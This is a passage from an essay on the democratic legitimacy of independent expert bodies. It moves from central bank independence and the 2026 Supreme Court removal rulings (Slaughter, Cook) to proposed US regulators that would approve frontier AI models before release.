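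Most real mandates do not meet Tucker's rules for writing them. He says the legislature should state the agency's purpose, objectives, powers and limits. Outsiders must be able to monitor the objective, and legislators must understand it. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, doubts that legislators could explain the equilibrium interest rate that appears in most monetary policy formulas, but expects they could explain why low inflation is good. If there are several objectives, the law should rank them, so that the agency turns to the second only when it has met the first.

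The agency should restrict people's freedom no more than its goal requires, and it should not create crimes, prosecute anyone or impose ruinous fines. Its members need secure jobs, and it should not depend on frequent budget votes. The law must spell out any power politicians have to override the agency, and they must use that power openly. A committee should make the agency's decisions, with one vote per member and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, along with data that let others test its forecasts.

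The rules also cover emergencies and extra duties. Only elected politicians may extend the agency's powers in a crisis, and the agency should try to consult them before it uses an existing power in a way nobody had imagined. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank (ECB) should have done this. An agency should take on a second mission only if it is closely tied to the first, and a separate committee should run it. Officials should also stay out of other political arguments. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, broke this rule when he publicly supported tax cuts and the privatisation of Social Security, the state pension.

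None of the main central banks fully meets the conditions. Congress has not ranked the Federal Reserve's goals. In Britain the law ranks the Bank of England's goals, but the government controls appointments and Parliament has no veto. A review in The American Interest calls the conditions "demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied" and treats them as a guide to good practice. They are more useful as a guide, but a guide can only show that one delegation is easier to defend than another, not that any of them is legitimate.

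### Good results as a claim to rule

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, based his defence of expert agencies more on their results. He called them non-majoritarian institutions, public bodies that neither voters nor their representatives directly control. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he linked the need for them to credible promises, as Tucker later did. Majone distinguished policies that can make almost everyone better off from policies that take from some people to give to others. He argued that experts could run the first kind and answer for the results, but that only a majority vote could legitimise the second.

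Few policies fall entirely on one side of this line. Over thirty years, low inflation may benefit nearly everyone, but each rate rise moves income from borrowers to savers and puts some people out of work. Majone could reply that these gains and losses roughly cancel out over a lifetime, since borrowers often become savers later. That may be true for a household with a mortgage, but probably not for someone who loses a job at 55 and never finds another.

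Majone (1998) accepted in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that delegation raises new problems of legitimacy, and argued for stronger accountability rather than less independence. He also observed that most European voters wanted economic integration without political union, and thought that keeping European policy away from party politics followed from this preference.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called a claim to rule based on results "output legitimacy", now the usual term. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he distinguished it, as legitimacy a government earns by solving people's problems, from input legitimacy, which comes from their participation and consent. He thought results could justify only a limited range of policies, and only if institutions made officials likely to serve the public. During the euro crisis, he argued that monetary union had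 taken economic management away from elected governments and then made their problems worse.

Tucker thinks it would be "foolhardy" to rest legitimacy on continuous good results, because every policy sometimes fails badly. Voters who are angry with a government can replace it and still respect the system, but they can't vote out a central banker. If a central bank's only claim to power is its record, it can't justify that power in a year of high inflation like 2022.

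### What makes the expert the boss

Any defence of delegation that starts from expertise faces Estlund's objection: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applied this objection to economists. If being right about policy gave people a right to rule, then the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to rule everyone else. He thinks expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, and he doubts that any group of experts would meet that condition.

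Reasonable people can doubt experts' judgment without doubting their intelligence, because a well-educated group may share a bias nobody has noticed. Central bankers have been an unusually narrow group. Political theorist Jens van 't Klooster cites figures for 20 developed countries showing that between 1950 and 2000, 95% of central bank board members were men and 47% had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Members with a finance background also preferred higher interest rates than those from government.

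The best reply is that central bankers can base their authority on Parliament's decision to give them the job, which it may reverse, rather than on knowing best. Estlund leaves room for this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) by accepting that some people can legitimately be bosses. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further, arguing that representative democracy already gives power to more competent people without running into Estlund's objections. Central bankers are one step further from the voters than members of Parliament, so the reply depends heavily on how much control Parliament really has over them.

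Another reply is that non-experts are not competent to decide. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that people who are ignorant or irrational about politics should not have power over others. The argument need not imply that experts have a right to rule, but applied to money, it would disqualify ministers who face an election. Tucker makes a constitutional version of this argument. A government that can print money can raise revenue through inflation, and so bypass the legislature's right to approve taxes. But disqualifying ministers need not put economists in charge. Tucker notes that a committee of Congress or a return to gold would also keep the power from the executive, though he doubts that modern voters would tolerate the swings in employment under a gold standard.

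Tankus (2025), in *Just Another Administrative Agency*, objects that this kind of argument for central bank independence is anti-democratic because it assumes that the public wants policy to be too loose. The objection fails against Barro and Gordon's theory. The public in their model wants low inflation but gets more than it wants because the government can't commit to keeping it low, so binding the government gives people what they prefer. Tankus's objection is stronger against anyone who would insulate central bankers because voters care too much about jobs, since voters should decide how much jobs matter.

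Estlund's own theory partly supports the authority of central banks that make mistakes. He compares democratic law to a jury's verdict, which other people should respect even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer by a procedure that reasonable people can accept. By this reasoning, the Bank of England did not lose its authority by misjudging inflation in 2021. But a jury decides whether someone broke the law, not what the law should be, so the comparison fails when a mandate leaves the central bank to choose between protecting jobs and stabilizing prices.

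### Choices about values

After the 2016 vote to leave the European Union, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to rise above its target. It could have raised interest rates to prevent this, but it estimated that doing so would put 250,000 more people out of work, and it chose the higher inflation. That choice is hard to reconcile with the defense of central bank independence that says central bankers only apply technical skill.

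van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, accepts that such decisions are political and still thinks a democracy may delegate them. He rejects the view of the economist Paul Samuelson, who told Congress in 1964 that American life had no place for a truly independent central bank. Elected politicians are too few to make every political choice, and they often lack the time or knowledge to make it well. A ban on delegating political choices would also stop voters from having an independent central bank if they wanted one. The government must instead show that better monetary policy makes up for the control it gives away.

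He concluded that the arrangements of the time, particularly at the ECB, no longer passed this test. Governments had justified independence when central banks used one tool for one main goal, but had not justified it again after central banks began buying company bonds and supervising individual banks. He suggested amending mandates to specify how central banks should weigh their goals, giving governments more say over the tools, and recruiting central bankers from a wider range of careers.

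Tucker's principles imply that if a legislature may knowingly delegate choices about values, the experts can defend almost anything as part of the job, and a vague promise does not bind anyone. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, replies that the line between technical and political choices is itself a political question, which legislatures should settle. He is probably right that philosophers can't settle it for them. But his argument supports only choices that a legislature actually decided to delegate. The governments that wrote the ECB's mandate in 1992 did not decide that the bank should hold over €2 trillion of bonds, because they hadn't considered the possibility.

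The political scientist Kathleen McNamara doubted that governments had good reasons even for the original delegation. In *Rational Fictions* (2002), she argued that central bank independence spread mainly because governments copied one another. An independent central bank made a country look modern and reliable to investors, especially in uncertain times, whether or not it improved the economy. Thatcher and Stone Sweet, in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, describe a similar spread of independent regulators across Western Europe, in fields from telecoms to health. Those regulators could have spread because of fashion or because many governments faced the same problem.

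A government can copy a good institution for a bad reason, so McNamara's history does not prove that independence was a mistake. The studies of political interference also provide better evidence for independence than governments had in the 1990s. Her argument is stronger against the claim that representatives chose the arrangement after proper debate. Labour's 1997 manifesto promised to reform the Bank of England but did not say that the Bank would set interest rates, which Gordon Brown announced five days after the election. Parliament passed the law the following year, and governments of both main parties have kept it since, which gives it some of the approval it lacked at the start.

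### Whether an unused power counts

The political theorist Leah Downey would not be satisfied with that kind of approval. In *Our Money* (2024) and related articles, she argues that democracy requires people to steer policy through their representatives, and that setting limits and checking whether experts stay within them is not enough. In her view, a legislature that never uses its power over money forgets how money works and what it could ask for. She also thinks people debate a subject seriously because they have the power to decide it, so explaining policy to legislators who have no part in it achieves little. In 2019 the Federal Reserve toured the country to hear the public's views on its strategy, but did not invite Congress to take part in the review.

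Downey wants Congress to manage monetary policy continuously, for example by making credit cheaper for some purposes than for others or by regularly renewing the central bank's charter. Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, calls this unworkable and asks whether Congress would also choose which antitrust cases to bring. The Civitas Institute, in another review, complains that Downey never shows that more political control would be desirable. Downey could fairly answer that she is arguing about who should decide, not who would decide best. But a legislature that chose interest rates each month would bring back the commitment problem, and voters have a right to choose an arrangement that avoids it.

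Requiring charters to be renewed is more practical, and the United States has tried it. Congress gave its first two national banks twenty-year charters. It refused to renew the first in 1811. In 1832 it voted to renew the second, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and the charter ran out in 1836. Congress also gave the regional Federal Reserve Banks twenty-year charters in 1913, but made them permanent in 1927. An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew the charter, but it also lets them pressure the central bank as the date approaches.

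Hughes's main reply is that Congress already uses its power. Since 1980 Congress has changed which banks the Federal Reserve regulates, how it supervises them, how it carries out monetary policy and whom it may lend to. Sarah Binder, a political scientist, and Mark Spindel, an investor, give a longer account in *The Myth of Independence* (2017), arguing that the Federal Reserve and Congress depend on each other. After a crisis, legislators blame the Federal Reserve and then rewrite its powers, often giving it more. Richardson (2026) describes two such changes. In 1935 Congress concentrated monetary policy in the Federal Open Market Committee, and the governors' long terms and protection from dismissal without good cause addressed the worry that presidents would influence its decisions. In 1977 Congress set the Federal Reserve's current goals and required its leaders to discuss them regularly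 with legislators.

This history suggests that Congress's power to revoke the delegation is real, but it also weakens the case for calling the Federal Reserve independent. If central bankers consider how Congress might react when they set interest rates, the commitment is less firm than the theory requires. Defenders can reply that passing a new law takes public debate and many votes, whereas Richard Nixon could press Arthur Burns in private. But a senator can also threaten new legislation in private.

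Binder and Spindel also describe why legislators might leave the goal alone. Congress can blame the Federal Reserve for a recession or inflation, so it has little to gain by specifying how much of each it would accept. Hughes's examples are mostly about regulation and lending, while the three goals still have their 1977 wording. Downey's criticism is therefore strongest on the goal, which is the part elected politicians are supposed to control.

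### A target that people no longer want

A central bank might hit a 2% inflation target for twenty years while most citizens came to prefer 4%, perhaps because a higher target would leave more room to cut interest rates in a recession. The experts would have shown great skill, which overseers could confirm from the published figures. But the bank could no longer claim output legitimacy, because hitting a target is a good result only for people who want that target. The delegation would also no longer meet Tucker's condition that preferences be stable.

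If the legislature chose a 2% inflation target, the bank should not switch to 4% on its own, because it would then be setting the goal as well as pursuing it. The legislature has to make that change. Until it does, the bank's decisions could remain legitimate on Estlund's account, just as citizens may have to pay a somewhat unjust tax until a majority repeals it.

Independence was meant to resist the temptation to surprise people with inflation. A 4% target announced well in advance would surprise nobody, though some economists would worry that the public had given in to that temptation. Lenders who had already fixed their terms would still lose, because a payment of €100 due in ten years would be worth about €82 in today's money at 2% inflation and about €68 at 4%. This is a good reason to give several years' notice, but not to keep the old target forever.

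In Britain, the Chancellor could change the inflation target in the next annual letter. In the United States, Congress could write a numerical target into law, though it would normally need 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. The ECB's Governing Council could raise its target itself, at the risk of a legal challenge. But giving employment the same weight as stable prices would require a treaty change, which any one of the 27 member states could block. The fourth claim in the defence, that the legislature can take the power back, is therefore close to false for the ECB, and Tucker himself treats the bank as an exception to the rule that an elected assembly can change the mandate.

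Even where an ordinary majority is enough, a change in public opinion might have no effect. Elections settle dozens of issues at once and few people choose a party for its inflation target, so a government could ignore the majority for years without losing a seat. A compulsory vote in the legislature every five or ten years would solve much of this problem without letting politicians set interest rates. Legislators might still keep the 2% target, but they would have to defend it to voters who wanted something else.

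## Legal protection from dismissal after the 2026 Supreme Court rulings

Periodic votes on the inflation target would do little to insulate central bankers from political pressure if a president could dismiss them. In the United States, the president appoints the Federal Reserve's seven governors with the Senate's consent, and they hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. Their 14-year terms end at two-year intervals, so a president who waits for terms to expire fills about two seats in four years, while one who could dismiss governors at will could remove all seven at once.

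For-cause protection lets the president remove an official only for a serious reason such as misconduct, not for a disagreement over policy. The United States relies on it heavily because US law has no public override. A president who dislikes an interest rate can't lawfully order a different one, so the obvious way to change the rate is to replace the officials who vote on it. A long term of office is no substitute, because without protection from removal it only limits how long an official may stay.

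The protection also matters to officials whom nobody has tried to dismiss, because a governor who expects to lose her job for raising interest rates may decide not to raise them. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that in 1988 the Supreme Court warned of the "coercive influence" of a power to remove commissioners at will.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down legal protection from dismissal at one major agency, with reasoning that also applies to many others, but upheld it at the Federal Reserve.

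### The end of Humphrey's Executor

The US constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president. It sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but doesn't mention dismissing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Woodrow Wilson could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it.

Nine years later, the Court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business practices, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only reasons the law allowed. The Court ruled against him because it thought the commission's work resembled that of a court or legislature more than the executive's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future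 of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied this precedent broadly to other agencies run by boards.

In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them under some 80 statutes. He reasoned that these are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them.

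Roberts relied partly on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of departments. He also borrowed an argument from Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, that voters can't tell whom to blame when several people share executive power. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and Roberts's solution is to make one elected person answer for everything. He added that agencies free of the president often end up more subservient to Congress.

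Slaughter replied that Congress may reasonably decide that some officials need protection. Roberts thought this would let Congress remove most of the government from the president's control, including the Justice Department. In her dissent, quoted by the ABA Journal, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the majority's theory "half-baked" and said it would upset agencies that Congress had designed for nonpartisan expertise, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

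Roberts's argument is reasonable where the main danger is an unaccountable official, but it does not address the commitment problem that led governments to delegate monetary policy. After *Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect the head of an agency like the FTC from dismissal even if the delegation meets all seven of Tucker's conditions.

### Why Lisa Cook stayed in office

Joe Biden appointed the economist Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, a federal housing official, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021 she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor before. Cook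 denies fraud, and her lawyers describe an "inadvertent error".

A district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to keep Cook in office during her lawsuit. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and the Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The government had accepted that the protection was constitutional, but argued that courts couldn't review the president's reasons, that his reasons were good enough in any case, and that a judge couldn't keep a dismissed governor in office while the case continued. Roberts, again writing for the majority, answered that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect let presidents dismiss governors at will.

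The law allows a president to remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. The government read it to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook argued that it covered only ineligibility and poor performance in office, which would rule out anything she did in 2021. The Court rejected both readings and set a "substantial threshold", which it did not fully define. Whether misconduct meets that threshold depends partly on how serious it was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges should ask whether the allegation shows that the governor is unfit for the job or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

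Deliberate fraud against a lender would be relevant to the duties of someone who helps regulate banks, while a careless mistake on a form would be much less so. The Court did not decide which had happened, or whether either would justify dismissal. Its reason for a high threshold was that almost anyone has made some mistake that a president could use as a pretext, and governors would remember this when they voted.

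The Court decided the case on procedure. It had said in 1901 that an official with a fixed term must receive notice of the charges and a hearing before removal, and it read the Federal Reserve Act the same way. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, none of which Trump gave her in his social media post. She was not entitled to a trial, and written arguments could be enough.

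Roberts then explained why the Federal Reserve could keep a protection that the FTC had lost on the same day. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and in 1781 it turned to a new bank with private shareholders. The First and Second Banks of the United States followed in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed the other five. Hamilton had wanted private control because even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve must both be and appear independent, and that its protection continues this tradition.

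Under Barro and Gordon's theory, a central bank that merely looks vulnerable to the president can face higher wage demands, even if every governor ignores him.

### The dissents of Thomas and Barrett

Justice Clarence Thomas disputed the historical comparison between the Federal Reserve and the first two national banks, which he wrote were corporations with no government powers. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as their lender of last resort. Paul Warburg, the banker who did most to design the Federal Reserve, wanted to copy Germany's Reichsbank and later called the 1913 Act "a most radical change". The Federal Reserve's board can fine firms and ban people from banking, which Thomas considers executive power. Because the Court held in *Slaughter* that all executive power belongs to the president, he saw no basis for letting the board use some of it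 independently.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, but she found the two decisions in "serious tension". Under *Slaughter*, any agency that enforces a law against private parties uses executive power and must be under the president's control. She asked how history could support both that rule and an exception to it, and whether history might justify other exceptions. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers were closely enough connected to monetary policy. She objected mainly that the Court had settled a constitutional question that the government had conceded and nobody had briefed.

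Roberts replied that the principle had stayed the same although the central bank had become more powerful. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a practical reason for settling the question. After *Slaughter*, even temporary doubt about whether Trump might dismiss several Federal Reserve governors at once could have caused economic turmoil. That is a good reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't explain why the constitution would treat the Federal Reserve differently. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the exception as resting on "shaky historical but strong prudential grounds".

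Thomas has the stronger historical argument. The early banks were independent mainly because private shareholders chose most of their directors, which is a poor precedent for protecting public officials who can punish private banks. The exception would be easier to defend if it covered only interest rates, but the Court also upheld the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers. Skinner's objection to independent bank supervision therefore failed, though the Court did not fully answer it.

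Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions, endorsing both the general rule and the exception. The other three justices in the *Cook* majority had dissented in *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve's position is still stronger than a vote of five to four suggests, because only Thomas said its protection was unconstitutional. Barrett, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have left that question open.

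### The second attempt to dismiss Cook

The Court had noted that Trump could try again to dismiss Cook if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. On 9 October 2026 he set up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate her, using a name that President William Howard Taft had given a similar panel and that Roberts had mentioned in his opinion. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* that the Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate the month before, although Trump wanted it cut. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose as chair, led that decision, but Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee, on which Cook has a vote.

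The panel, made up of Trump's top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other Trump appointees, will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. In early November she and the Justice Department jointly asked a judge to pause her lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). On 17 November her lawyer said she would not attend the hearing, and called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The White House had warned that the panel might hold her absence against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the date of the hearing as 14 December. In early December Cook was still a governor, and the Supreme Court had not decided whether the alleged fraud would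 count as cause.

The Court required a chance to respond but did not say that the panel must be impartial, so the procedure may only delay a dismissal. Cook's stronger protection is that judges can later examine the president's reasons. They might well give weight to how quickly Trump demanded her resignation, within half an hour of the accusation. September's rate rise is weak evidence that the pressure has not given Trump control of interest rates, but it is only one decision, and we can't tell from it whether some members would have wanted a larger rise without the pressure.

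A euro area government has much less room to try this. The European Central Bank's statute is part of the EU treaties. Only the Court of Justice can remove a member of the bank's Executive Board, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies, and only if the member has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the requirements of the job. Governors of national central banks can appeal to the same court. In 2019 it annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, whom the authorities suspected of bribery, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. Congress could repeal the Federal Reserve's protection with an ordinary law, but changing the European protection, like changing the bank's mandate, would require amending the treaties.

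### What a new US agency could expect

An AI approval body created by Congress would decide which systems companies may deploy. It would be enforcing a law against private parties, so under *Slaughter* the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The Federal Reserve's exception wouldn't protect them, because it rests on a history of central banking that dates to the 1790s, and AI regulation has no comparable history.

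Putting the new board inside the Federal Reserve would also be legally risky. A footnote in *Cook* says the ruling does not suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Court left some other options open, but each has a drawback.

| Type of body | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A board that makes binding decisions about companies | Almost certainly not | The president can replace members who refuse an approval |
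| A board that only gives advice | Probably, if it has no executive power | Ministers or companies can ignore it |
| Junior officials and civil servants | Undecided | Their superiors would still answer to the president |
| A specialised court outside the ordinary judiciary | Undecided | It would settle disputes, not run a testing programme |

Some proposals for AI boards try to avoid these limits on legal protection from dismissal. Congress could also give a new board long terms, its own income and a duty to publish its reasons. None of this would make it unlawful for the president to dismiss a member, but it could make a dismissal more embarrassing, and the Senate might refuse to confirm an unsuitable successor.

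The ruling weakens Walsh's reply to McCallum that institutions are harder to change than policies. A president who disliked a new AI board's decisions could dismiss its members by letter, as Trump did at the FTC, without changing the board's statute. But the ruling applies only in the United States. The British Parliament could protect the members of an AI board with an ordinary statute, as it did for the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee.

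## Proposed expert bodies for approving AI systems

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for a time. OpenAI significantly changed a model before release at officials' request. Both companies called the measures excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes officials as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

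Several people and companies have proposed expert bodies that would make such decisions under published rules. Most of these bodies would test a whole model before its release. Only one proposal is mainly about autonomy steps.

### A private regulator under public supervision

The most popular model in 2026 was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers have to join and fund it. Congress has used the same form for electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

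*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Technical staff would write the rules, and separate enforcement staff would audit the companies. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for use only by the developer's own employees. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Thomas would build that agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests advanced models.

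Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The developers would jointly elect the industry members, and an independent candidate would need a majority of both groups. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a member. A charge on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by Congress, would fund the board. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

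Google published a similar plan in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, followed with an essay on 14 July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts. Thomas would rather have people who are good at questioning companies, "closer to the profile of an activist investor than an eminent academic". The House of Lords committee's complaint that Bank of England policymakers thought too much alike gives some support to Thomas's view.

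Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, helped develop a third version, in which the AI regulator would report to the SEC. When the plan became public in July, its backers had not decided which tests the regulator would run or who would fund it. The SEC has long supervised bodies like FINRA, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats.

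### Whether a private board escapes presidential control

Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies, so Thomas sees no reason to prefer one agency over another for its formal independence. He looks to the private board for independence instead, because its members would not be government officials and the president could not dismiss them.

But the president would still control the agency above the board, which could veto new board members, reject the board's rules and refuse to approve its budget. If the board blocked a favoured company's model, the company could appeal to the agency, and the president could dismiss officials who would not reverse the decision. The agency could also act against a model the board had passed. The board's independence would therefore protect its first decision and the evidence behind it, but not the final outcome.

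Thomas would require the agency to give reasons when it makes rules, limit which subjects it could edit, and let courts review disputes. These conditions make his design closer to Canada's public override than to an independent central bank. Politicians could get the decisions they wanted, but they would often have to act openly. The conditions would protect less against a private threat to hold up the budget.

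Congress probably couldn't make the board more independent by weakening the agency. Courts do not let Congress give coercive power to a private body unless public officials keep final authority over it. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, focuses mainly on this problem. In a 2024 case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA likely could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Losing the right to release a model could cost an AI company far more than expulsion costs most brokers. Frazier argues that enough supervision to satisfy the courts would bring back the appeals and delays that a private body was supposed to avoid.

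He expects the agency's role to grow in any case, because this happened in finance. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to change the exchanges' rules and to enforce the law itself.

Frazier proposes that Congress charter several smaller private bodies, each supervised by a federal agency with expertise in its field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would write and run tests, but only a federal agency could fine a company or block a model. CAISI would set a common minimum standard so that companies could gain little by seeking out the most lenient body. The plan suits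 autonomy poorly because no existing department regulates how much an AI system may do unsupervised, and a coding agent that publishes its own changes could raise problems in several fields at once.

### Industry capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A FINRA-style body is especially vulnerable because the industry funds it and has seats on its board. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* and would give self-regulation only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

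Thomas replies that companies want their rivals to face scrutiny, so some member will always favour enforcing a given rule. Thomas also argues that the charge on computing power would spread the cost widely, giving any one developer less influence over the budget, and that if the body wrote weak rules or none, the agency could write its own, which the companies would rather avoid.

Rivalry between companies should help prevent rules that favour one of them, but it does little to prevent rules that are equally lax for everyone. The independent majority is meant to prevent that, yet each independent member would need the approval of most industry members to get a seat. Rogoff's solution to inflation was for the government to appoint someone stricter than itself, whereas Thomas's procedure could screen out strict candidates. The funding is also less independent than it looks, because some of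 the largest sellers of computing power, including Google, develop advanced models too.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory body that would give every member company a board seat. It answers concerns about industry capture by arguing that capture threatens any form of regulation. Technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, it argues, and a self-regulatory body would at least give outsiders a formal role. This is a fair reason to prefer such a body to doing nothing, but it doesn't show that a private body would resist industry influence better than a government one.

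The public majority on FINRA's board may not last. Thomas describes independent members as a primary defence against capture and cites the board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, which would undo a reform that followed enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. A law creating an AI body would itself have to require an independent majority, or the board and a sympathetic agency could later agree to remove it.

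Nguyen and colleagues would divide funding by task. Only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Research institutes and civil rights groups would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit to funding and model access together for several years. Evaluators currently need a company's permission to examine each release, which gives them a reason not to offend the company.

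### Evaluators and examiners inside government

Some designs keep the experts in government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would make CAISI permanent, pay for it from the federal budget and have its director report to a senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

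If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. A Congress or president who disliked the evaluations could make them almost meaningless by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing anything.

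In Britain in the mid-1990s, the Governor of the Bank of England also only gave published advice, but an elected Chancellor made the decision. OpenAI would leave it to the company that wants to sell the model, which fits badly with the blueprint's own principle that representative government should decide how society manages the risks. The blueprint does allow for CAISI to take on more responsibilities later, and a company that released a model against published advice would at least risk its reputation.

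ARI would give the government much more power. Each large developer would publish a plan for managing five kinds of risk, one of which is autonomy, including loss of human control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these plans and examine whether companies met them. Private firms might later help check compliance, but only the government could judge whether a plan was adequate or impose a penalty. Developers would pay these firms through a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules address the credit rating problem more directly than Thomas's charge on computing power does.

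In an emergency, named senior officials could halt the development of a model or recall one already in use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The Treasury's emergency orders to the Bank of England also expire unless another institution supports them. Court review would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the plan would do little to protect a strict regulator from a president who wanted a lenient one.

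In May 2026, two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School proposed modeling AI supervision on bank supervision. Bank examiners often work inside the banks they oversee and see information that the banks could not safely publish. Under the proposal, industry fees would fund the AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders, and the president could remove them, but its staff would have some protection from daily political pressure. The professors argued that banks change too much for one-time approval to work. The same is true of an AI agent whose owner keeps giving it new tools and permissions.

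*Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post that quotes the proposal for bank-style supervision of AI companies, objects that bank examiners failed to prevent the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, and that officials might leak AI companies' secrets. Both risks are real, and copying bank supervision could also copy the vague legal standard that Skinner criticised.

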